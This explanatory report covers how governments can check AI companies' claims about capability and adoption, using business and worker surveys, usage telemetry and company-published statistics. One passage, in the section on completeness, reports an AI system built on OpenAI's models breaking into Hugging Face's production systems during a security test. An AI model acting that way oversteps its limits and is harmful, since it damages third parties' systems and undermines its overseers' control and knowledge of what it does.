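# How governments can check what AI companies say about capability and adoption

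## What companies claim and what it takes to check a claim

A frontier developer, as policy researchers use the term, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are only a handful, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they supply much of what governments know about AI. An official who wants to learn what the newest model can do, how many firms use it or whether it is replacing programmers will often begin with a company's blog post, an executive's interview or a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its test results and safeguards. Officials can also use independent evidence from surveys, spending records, electricity use, outside tests and audits. Each source is useful for checking only some claims, so it helps to sort the claims first.

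AI companies make four kinds of claims. Capability claims are about what a model can do, such as finish a programming task that takes a skilled person twelve hours. Adoption claims are about how many people or firms use a product, and how heavily. Internal use claims are about how a developer uses its own models, including unreleased ones. Output claims are about the effects of all this use, such as more software, faster research or fewer jobs. In practice, people often confuse the four. "AI writes most of our code" is a claim about internal use. It doesn't show that the model can do an engineer's job (capability) or that the company now builds things much faster (output), though many listeners take it to mean both.

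### Why governments depend on company statements

Most of the relevant records are private. Companies keep usage telemetry, the records software automatically produces as people use it, on their own servers. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access or a law requires it to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

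AI developers often leave out details needed to check what they publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Several contributors to that paper work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger role for outside assessors. But Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing effort in 2023, describes a similar problem from the government side. That effort is now a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI (until recently CAISI). Taylor (2026) recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that evaluators needed to work inside and alongside the companies, but his small team had neither the funding nor the access to do so. He says the gap has not closed.

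This dependence matters because companies have a stake in the answer. They may overstate to investors, customers and recruits, and understate to regulators and a worried public. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider how sensitive each of 14 possible measures of the automation of AI research would be. They expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported. Experiments that compare AI working alone with people working with AI could embarrass a company whatever the result. If the mixed teams do much better, that could hurt the marketing of autonomous agents, and if AI does better alone, that could feed fears about unemployment or loss of control. These expectations are based on companies' motives, not on a record of what companies have done.

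Layoffs are somewhat better documented. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies announced US job cuts and the reasons cited for them. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that AI accounted for 142,393 of the cuts announced in 2026 up to the end of November, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 by the same point in 2025. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file the legally required notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The National Law Review reports that a little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

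The contrast does not prove that anyone lied, because the two counts cover different places and only partly overlapping periods, and an employment lawyer Giella interviewed points out that employers lack clear guidance on what should count. But we would expect such a contrast if mentioning AI makes a cost-cutting announcement sound like strategy, while ticking a box on a state form only invites questions.

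### A worked example: "AI writes 90% of our code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when questioned he added that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, tried to check this from outside the company. It put the share nearer 50% of merged lines (lines accepted into a shared codebase) across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. With useful throwaway scripts included, it estimated that the overall share was probably closer to 90% than 50%. Redwood had no access to the code and based its estimates on public remarks and private conversations with employees.

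The difficulty lies mostly in the sentence. Until the speaker fixes five things, there is nothing definite to check.

The share of code attributed to AI depends on whether a company counts characters, lines, commits (saved batches of edits) or merged changes. If a model wrote three lines of a hundred-line change, the whole change may still count as AI-assisted. Companies use different units, so their figures can't be ranked. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that figure alongside a Microsoft estimate of 20% to 30% of the code "in some projects" and a Meta target that 55% of code changes in certain groups be "agent-assisted". Figures for Google alone also differ. The TechSpot article puts its share in 2024 at 25% of new code, while *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported 50% of code characters in June of that year.

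Then comes the denominator, where Google has published an unusually clear case. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, measured code completion, a tool that suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types, over four weeks in March 2025. Write A for the characters of AI suggestions that programmers accepted, T for the characters they typed and P for those they pasted (leaving out very long pastes). Then:

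AI share with pasted text = A / (A + T + P) = 28.7%

AI share without pasted text = A / (A + T) = 70.6%

The 70.6% and 28.7% figures are both correct and describe the same tool in the same weeks, but only the 28.7% counts pasted text. Together they imply that of every 100 characters, about 29 came from the AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Google's 50% from the year before also left out pasted text, so it should be compared with the 70.6%, which shows a rise. Comparing it with the 28.7% would wrongly suggest that AI use had fallen.

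The total amount of code can also grow. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* observed that when a tool makes some kind of code easier to write, people will produce more of it. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. She now writes 90, and an AI tool adds 810 lines of tests and plotting scripts. The AI share is 810 out of 900, or 90%, but the tool has replaced only ten lines of her daily work.

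A claim needs a start date, an end date and, for any comparison, a baseline. An Anthropic article reports that the AI-written share of the company's merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, so an undated percentage is close to meaningless. Baselines can also change within a single document. The article's introduction says that engineers ship eight times as much code as they did "from 2021-2025", but a later passage says that they merge eight times as much as in 2024.

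Google's formula counts an AI-generated character when the programmer accepts it and does not adjust for later deletions or rewrites. A count of merged lines is taken later and so reflects more of that editing, but it does not show how closely anyone read the code or how much instruction the model needed.

The last thing to check is the source of the data. A percentage may come from editor logs, software that attributes merged lines to a person or a model, a staff survey or an executive's general impression. Anthropic says that its attribution system has gaps, and that the lines not credited to its model include auto-generated code that no person wrote. Redwood Research sensibly gives little weight to off-the-cuff remarks and a good deal to specific, precise statements in system cards, which have more safeguards against error.

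A checkable version of the claim could read: "In May, AI wrote 90% of the lines our engineers merged into production, excluding auto-generated files. We traced authorship from tool logs, and engineers rewrote 15% of those lines before merging." An outsider with the logs could recompute these figures, and a company that made the original claim seriously should be able to provide them.

It would still be a claim about internal use. Tabachnyk and colleagues call such shares "proxy" metrics for productivity, and they tried to measure the effect more directly for another tool, which edits code on a written instruction. They compared about 36,000 Google developers who took up the tool during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. Adopters went on to submit 17.5% more code changes a month. That is a real gain but far short of tenfold, and the comparison rests on statistical adjustment because developers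 chose for themselves whether to adopt. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, code review was the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

Even if people agreed on the facts, they could still disagree about what the facts mean. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who see AI use inside the leading companies as a sign that fully automated research is approaching, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

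Adoption claims need the same scrutiny. Over three months, weekly users of Google's editing tool doubled while weekly prompts grew 3.5 times. A company could report either number as growth, so readers would need to know whether it measured users or prompts.

### Judging independence

A figure's source matters as much as its definition. To judge how independent the figure is, it helps to ask who chooses what to measure, who holds the raw data, who pays, and who decides on publication.

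Google chose the measure, held the data and decided what to publish in its own study. The numbers may still be right, and a company trying to flatter itself would probably not have published the 28.7% figure, but nobody outside Google can rerun the calculation. Chen and Stratton's study is more independent. They are Harvard economists funded by fellowships and research programmes, and their data came from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, which reviewed the manuscript only to make sure that it disclosed nothing proprietary. Jellyfish still holds the records, so anyone who wants to repeat the work needs its consent. Redwood chose its own measure and decided what to publish, but its check was weak because, without the data, it could only make an estimate.

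The more common worry about testing is the opposite arrangement, in which assessors have access but not independence. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the frontier developers would fund and that would test models they volunteer. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating ones the company has picked. They also point out that developers who now grant access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A company that can veto the report can keep bad results from the public, even if the assessor chose the test, ran it and paid for it.

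### True, representative, complete

To check whether a company's statement is true, a government has to recompute it from the underlying records. A true statement can still mislead, and checking for that takes different work.

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). There is no reason to doubt him, but he runs the product, so his habits are poor evidence about the average engineer at Anthropic, let alone elsewhere. Checking whether a case is representative requires knowing the whole group it came from and drawing a sample that the company did not choose.

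Anthropic's own research shows how a true figure can be badly unrepresentative when quoted alone. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and the best model beat the human choice 64% of the time. The article warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and a footnote reports that on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

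Completeness is the hardest of the three to check, because an outsider can't tell what is missing without a list of every test the company ran or every incident it recorded, and the company keeps that list. Sometimes the company does not know what is missing either. In the summer of 2026, a system built on OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a security test. By Taylor's account, Hugging Face had already found and stopped the break-in, and OpenAI took another five days to realise that one of its tests was the cause. Even a candid report from OpenAI during those days would have left the incident out.

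*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, argued that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and that independent certification could be one way to do so. It also acknowledged the concern that compulsory certification before release could favour large incumbents. Whoever has to provide the evidence, it must be relevant to the specific claim.

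| Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what a model can do | Outside tests of released models; government tests; audits | Little reach into unreleased models without the developer's consent |
| Adoption: how widely people and firms use it | Surveys; usage telemetry; spending records | Different units: people, firms, requests, money |
| Internal use: how far the developer relies on its own models | Compelled disclosure (information a company must give by law); audits; staff surveys; the split of computing power between tasks | Records almost entirely in company hands |
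| Output: what the use has changed | Studies comparing adopters with non-adopters; company accounts; layoff notices | Hard to separate AI from other causes |

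## Surveys of businesses and workers

Adoption claims are the easiest of the four kinds to check without a company's help, because a government can ask the adopters directly. Statistical agencies choose their own samples and questions, hold the answers themselves and publish on a fixed schedule. But it is hard to write a good survey question about AI use. For late 2025, serious US surveys put adoption at 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%. The surveys counted different things, which explains only part of the spread.

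### How the Census Bureau asks

The main US source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000. A different panel receives the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks for a year. Answering takes about nine minutes. The survey covers nonfarm businesses with at least one employee, which excludes self-employed people without staff.

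Most businesses do not reply to the Bureau's survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a member of the Federal Reserve Board's staff, counts about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% for a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added that winter, which still brought in about 117,000 responses. Samples this large keep the sampling error for the national rate small. But if firms that use AI are more or less willing than others to respond, the rate will be off, and collecting more responses of the same kind won't fix it.

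Successive rounds also come from different panels, so a one-point change between two rounds means little. Allen averages four rounds at a time for this reason.

### What changes of wording did to the series

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau's core question was "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The Bureau deliberately kept the question narrow. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question covered production, not simple tasks like drafting emails. A bakery whose owner wrote her advertisements with a chatbot could correctly answer no.

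On November 17, 2025, the Bureau replaced the final words with "in any of its business functions". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the old series had risen slowly, from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. The new series opened at 17.3%, and nearly all of the jump came from the change in wording rather than new adoption.

The jump was uneven across industries. Allen finds that measured adoption rose by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Those figures imply a move from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from under 5% to about 12% in manufacturing. A consultant who drafts with AI was already using it to produce a service, but a factory that used AI only in its marketing or accounts department was not producing goods with it, and became an adopter when the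 question changed. Bonney and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Firms that use AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52%), and production is among the least common uses.

Joining the two series would show a boom that did not happen. It was also easy to read too much into the old series. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reran the numbers a year later. Under the old wording, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees had slipped from around 14% to 12% over the summer of 2025. Under the new wording, it rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. Firms of that size supply only about 2% of BTOS responses, or roughly 440 a round, so estimates for them are noisy.

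The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order on what the government calls AI. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison calls the new language absurd but hopes the bracketed explanation will prevent confusion. The Bureau also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with ones that a small business owner is more likely to recognise, including data analysis, marketing and customer service. The strange name might lower the number of businesses that report using AI, though the plainer examples might raise it.

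So far the national rate has barely moved. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of Census data, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, the last round with the old name. The rate was 24.2% in the next round and 25.0% in the one after, which covered the two weeks to November 1. In health care the rate dropped three points when the name changed, but it had moved by about that much between rounds several times before. If the Bureau gave each wording to half the sample for a few rounds, analysts could measure the effect of a change directly.

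### Four answers for the end of 2025

In an earlier Federal Reserve comparison that Allen cites, Crane, Green and Soto looked at 16 surveys and found that estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Allen's own note compares only three good surveys, and their estimates range even more widely.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | What the rate measures | Estimate |
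|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, December 2025 | About 20,000 businesses a round | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Share of firms | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 5,000 to 6,000 working-age adults | Generative AI "for your job" | Share of workers | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 1,032 business executives | Text generation with large language models | Share of workers whose firm uses it | 54% |
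| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | The same executives | Any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | Share of workers whose firm uses it | 78% |

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey that asks about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty every month, but as of Allen's note it had included the AI questions only once.

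Surveys differ in how they count a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of whom use a chatbot. The BTOS counts it as one firm that reports using AI, with no more weight than a restaurant with four staff. A survey of workers counts 50 users and 950 non-users. The Atlanta Fed's estimate counts all 1,000 employees, because they all work at a firm that uses AI.

### Counting firms and counting workers

A firm-weighted adoption rate is the share of firms that use AI, with each firm counting once whatever its size. An employment-weighted rate is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI, so large firms count for more. Both can be calculated by sorting firms into size classes, multiplying the adoption rate in each class by that class's share of the total, and adding up the results. The firm-weighted rate uses each class's share of firms, and the employment-weighted rate uses its share of workers.

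The shares below are Allen's figures for the US economy. Willison published the adoption rates, which are BTOS averages over the six rounds to October 4, 2026. The 22.6% rate for firms with 1 to 49 staff is the simple average of the four smaller size classes that the Bureau reports.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
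|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | | | | about 23% | about 34% |

The same survey answers give an AI use rate of 23% when weighted by firm and 34% when weighted by employment. The firm-weighted rate, calculated from four size classes, matches the published national rate, which averages 23.3% over the same six rounds. Small firms account for nearly all of the firm-weighted rate, and large firms for two-thirds of the employment-weighted one. If every firm with 250 or more employees adopted AI, the firm-weighted rate would rise by about half a point, while the employment-weighted rate would roughly double, to 68%. A government worried about jobs at large employers could therefore miss a big rise in AI use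 there if it watched only the headline BTOS rate, which is weighted by firm.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Census Bureau researchers, does this calculation more accurately, using individual responses. It puts adoption in the winter of 2025–26 at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. That gap is wider than the one in the table, probably in part because the table's four size classes are too coarse at the top. A firm with 300 staff is in the same class as one with 300,000, and in sectors such as finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms use AI. The employment-weighted rate is about 1.8 times the firm-weighted one, compared with more than three times in an earlier government survey, the 2018 Annual Business Survey. McElheran, in *AI Adoption in America*, reports that fewer than 6% of firms in that survey used any of five AI-related technologies, but just over 18% did when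 weighted by employment.

### What weighting leaves unexplained

Allen judged that samples and units of analysis were probably the biggest reason for the differences among the three surveys. The Census Bureau's 32% came out a month after that note, and it makes the explanation look incomplete. The 32% and the Atlanta Fed's 78% describe the same country at about the same time, and both weight firms by employment. So weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, and 46 points remain. The Atlanta Fed's own data point the same way, since its rate is still 69.4% when every firm in its sample counts equally. (That sample does lean towards larger firms.)

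The wording probably matters more. The Atlanta Fed shows executives a list of seven technologies, including "data processing using machine learning" and "other", and counts a firm that uses any of them as an adopter. A list reminds people of technologies they would not have thought of as AI. The BTOS asks a single yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. Allen adds that after two years of questions about producing goods or services, some BTOS respondents may still assume that the Bureau only wants to hear about substantial use. But counting only the executives' answers on large language models, a narrower category than AI, still gives a rate of 54%, well above 32%. The list therefore can't explain the whole gap, and who answers must matter too.

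### What respondents know and what they admit

In the last four rounds of the BTOS in 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Leaving them out would raise the 18% to about 20%, and counting them all as users would raise it to 28% or 29%. Even the higher figure would not close the gap with the executives. The same problem shows up in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics (ONS) finds that larger businesses are much more likely to be unsure how far their staff use AI.

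Employees may also use AI without telling anyone. Allen mentions surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found a fair amount of workplace use happened without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. He doubts this still explains much, because executives themselves now report such high rates of use.

Surveys of workers give some reason to think it does matter for the BTOS. Their results agree closely once the question specifies a time period, which makes them easier to trust than the headlines suggest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Of those, 70% had used it in the last week and 24% used it every day, or 38.5% and 13% of all workers. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults in the Real-Time Population Survey had used generative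 AI for work in the past week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Daily use in that survey was 12% in November 2025. The polling firm Gallup found 13% daily use in early 2026, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). The headline figure of half includes people who use AI a few times a year.

The Census Bureau's winter questions asked firms separately whether their workers used AI for work tasks. About 23% of firms said yes, five points more than the share that reported using AI in a business function. Those firms employed 41% of workers, which matches the share of workers who use generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey. But if 41% of workers use it, the firms with at least one user must employ far more than 41% of workers, because very few firms have a workforce made up entirely of users. The two surveys cover slightly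 different groups of workers, but the difference is too small to explain this. Since several worker surveys roughly agree, it is more likely that the person answering for the firm often does not know what colleagues are doing.

Executives might have the opposite bias. When generative AI was new and companies worried about leaks, admitting to its use could be awkward. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using it, as proof that they are pursuing efficiency. The evidence is indirect. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firms actively use AI. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%. This difference does not show that managers exaggerate how much they use AI, and Allen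 says the question needs more research.

### Expected and actual use

The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) study by Highfill and Samuels, compared those forecasts with what firms reported six months later. Adoption at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and then about as expected. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

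BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences among industries. For most of the period the actual rate was below 10%, so a two-point error was a fifth or more of the actual rate. The latest forecasts also look low. Bonney and colleagues reported in spring 2026 that firms' answers pointed to about 22% by the autumn, and the rate reached 24.6% by early October. Firms' expectations are a reasonable guide to direction, but a government that planned around them this year would have somewhat underestimated adoption.

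Highfill and Samuels also tested whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI, by comparing the reasons firms gave for using it in 2016–2018 with later output and productivity in the same industries. Productivity later grew relatively faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. In industries where firms had wanted to automate labour, there was no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth. Highfill and Samuels caution that the data are coarse. Today's models are also very different from those the firms were using.

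### Official figures outside the United States

The European Union's statistics agency, Eurostat, coordinates a yearly survey of enterprises with ten or more employees. In the latest EU-wide results, for 2025, 20% of enterprises used AI, up 6.5 points in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The rate ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. National figures for 2026 suggest that the EU-wide rate is already well out of date. In Germany, the rate rose from 26% to 37%, according to the national statistics office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (Destatis, 2026). In Finland, it rose 17 points to 55%, and was 83% among enterprises with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

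In surveys, 37% of German firms report using AI, compared with 25% of American firms, but this ranking is unreliable until someone puts both surveys' questions to the same firms. Differences in the questions may explain the gap. Eurostat publishes separate rates for particular uses of AI, such as analysing written language, and firms that go through a list of uses will probably report more than firms that answer one question about the past fortnight. Firm size is a less likely explanation, even though the German figure leaves out the smallest firms. American firms with one to four employees report slightly more AI use (23.3%) than those with 10 to 19 (22.1%), so excluding the smallest firms would hardly change the US rate.

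UK surveys give different rates of AI use among businesses. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) found that a quarter of businesses were using AI in late December 2025, up 15 percentage points since September 2023. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), another government survey, gives 41%, but only for businesses that handle digitised data. Those are 86% of all businesses, so the overall rate is about 35% if the rest use no AI. A survey by the British Chambers of Commerce and the IT company Atos found 54%, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). These surveys came within months of one another, so growth can't explain much of the difference. A minister could cite any of the three. The ONS series is best for tracking change because it has run since 2023.

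### Which survey answers which question

Allen's advice to choose the survey by the question holds up well, with one amendment. He treats the Survey of Business Uncertainty as a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools through their employers, but the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate now gives a much lower estimate of a similar quantity. The true figure is probably between the two, since BTOS respondents seem to miss some use and the list given to executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty includes many things that aren't AI tools for staff.

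| Question | Best survey evidence | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| What share of US businesses use AI? | BTOS, firm-weighted | 25.0%, two weeks to November 1, 2026 |
| What share of US workers are at firms that use AI? | BTOS, employment-weighted, with the Survey of Business Uncertainty as an upper bound | 32% and 78%, winter 2025–26 and November 2025 |
| What share of US workers use generative AI at work? | Real-Time Population Survey | 39.2% in the past week, second quarter of 2026 |
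| How does adoption compare across EU countries? | Eurostat's enterprise survey | 20% overall in 2025 |

Governments can roughly check an AI company's claim about how many businesses use its product against the first row, and a claim about workers against the third. None of these surveys includes product names, so they can show that a claim is implausible but cannot confirm one company's share.

These surveys also don't measure intensity well. In the BTOS, a firm that tried a chatbot once last week counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Some surveys count the AI technologies each firm uses, but a firm that goes from one trial user of a language model to a thousand daily users still has one technology. TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* reports that the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm in the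 UK rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in about three years, which commentators took to mean that use was not deepening. Hours of use are a better measure. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers used generative AI during 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% about two years earlier. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* averaged 1.5 hours a week.

Intensity of use can also change quickly while adoption rates rise slowly. The research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Over the same months, the BTOS rate rose from about 19% to 23%. The two are not strictly comparable because the poll includes personal use, but asking firms only whether they use AI would miss most of a change like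 this in how often people use it.

The surveys collect almost no data on spending. The winter BTOS questions covered whether firms had invested in new technology or training for AI, but none of the headline adoption rates reflects how much anyone pays. Adoption rates based on payment records can differ greatly from survey rates. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index in which more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, about twice the BTOS rate.

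Surveys can only collect opinions about AI's effects. Workers who estimate how much time AI has saved them have to imagine how long the job would have taken without it. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 31% of those who had used AI in the last week said it saved them one to two hours, and 10% said it saved them no time. Answers to the Real-Time Population Survey add up to a saving of 2.2% of all work hours. Even if that figure is right, it does not show what people did with the time.

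Most firms report that AI has not changed their employment. Tabarrok reports that in the BTOS for the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the past six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% saw no effect. *Firm Data on AI* found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. But the BTOS results count firms, so a firm that cut 10,000 jobs counts as much as one that cut a single job. The 2.0% is therefore compatible with the 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or with a much larger number.

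Linking survey answers to economic records is more promising, but the two have to cover the right periods. In a study listed in BEA's *Latest Research*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels examine whether industries and states with frequent AI use in 2025–2026 had stronger economic performance over 2016–2024. Most of that performance came before the AI use, so even a strong link could just mean that thriving industries adopted AI sooner.

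## Usage data from companies and from outside them

AI developers can measure how often people use their products from usage records instead of asking them. Anthropic and OpenAI now regularly publish statistics based on samples of these records. The statistics can show within weeks which tasks people use a chatbot for and how much of the work they hand over, which surveys do poorly. But each developer has data only on its own customers and decides what to count.

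### How conversations become statistics

The company samples messages or conversations. An AI model labels each one, software adds up the labels, and the company removes or blurs small groups before publishing.

The first version of OpenAI's dataset, Signals, covers July 2024 to December 2025. Its documentation describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month and includes the instructions given to the labelling model. The model classifies a user's latest message, in the context of earlier ones, by whether it is probably part of the user's job. For example, "Rewrite this HR complaint" counts as work, but "does ice reduce pimples?" does not. The model is also instructed to sort messages by topic and by whether the user wants information, wants something done or is only expressing a view.

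Anthropic labels whole conversations. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used data from one week in November 2025. It drew a million conversations from its consumer plans and a million records from its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Anthropic's model, Claude, then matched the conversations and records to tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what each occupation does.

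The occupation labels therefore describe tasks rather than users' jobs. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 users. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions. When a manager asks Claude to fix a script, the conversation counts as programming. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of consumer conversations in November 2025, but this does not mean that a third of users were programmers.

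Nobody at Anthropic reads most of the conversations, which protects users but makes labelling errors hard to find. The company compared its newer labels with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had sent in as feedback, which it says does not fully represent normal traffic. It aims only for "directional accuracy". For one label, Claude judges whether it succeeded, and it judged that it had in 67% of consumer conversations and 49% of API records. A government should not treat those figures as capability results, since Claude is assessing its own work.

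Small changes in method can also look like changes in behaviour. The share of consumer conversations in which people handed Claude a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic thinks that new product features may explain the fall and that the August figure overstated the trend. It also switched to a newer labelling model between August and November, though it says such switches usually have modest effects. Results can also depend on which records are counted. The January edition puts computer and mathematical tasks at 46% of API records in one chapter and 52% in another, and leaving out records that match no occupation would produce a gap like that.

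A one-week sample can also mislead because usage changes from day to day. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week would have badly overstated the demand for tax help. Anthropic has sampled continuously since the June edition.

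Privacy protection limits the detail in published usage data. OpenAI (2026) explained when it launched Signals that it publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups and adds random noise to them. The noise provides a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, that the published figures reveal very little about any single message. It hardly affects national totals, but it makes figures for small groups less accurate. Small groups also have larger sampling errors. If 10% of messages concern some topic, a random sample of 100,000 messages will usually estimate that share to within 0.2 percentage points. With a sample of 500, the margin is about 2.6 points, before any noise is added.

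### What the developers leave out

| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index, January 2026 | Consumer chats and direct API records from one week | Business chat plans, API use through cloud platforms, rival products | Download totals and labelling instructions |
| Anthropic Economic Index, June 2026 | Continuous samples of chat, agent products and the direct API | API use through cloud platforms, rival products | Download totals |
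| OpenAI Signals, October 2026 | Messages from personal ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026 | Business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, rival products | Download and reuse totals |
| Microsoft's AI diffusion reports | Country estimates scaled up from Microsoft's own telemetry | Direct records of use on rivals' systems | Read the estimates and the outline of the method |

These gaps are mostly in business use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that it probably understates business and technical work. OpenAI also leaves out users under 18 and those who opted out of having their data used for training. Anthropic's API figures cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, but many companies reach its models through a cloud provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) lists the bank Goldman Sachs and the legal AI company Harvey among them.

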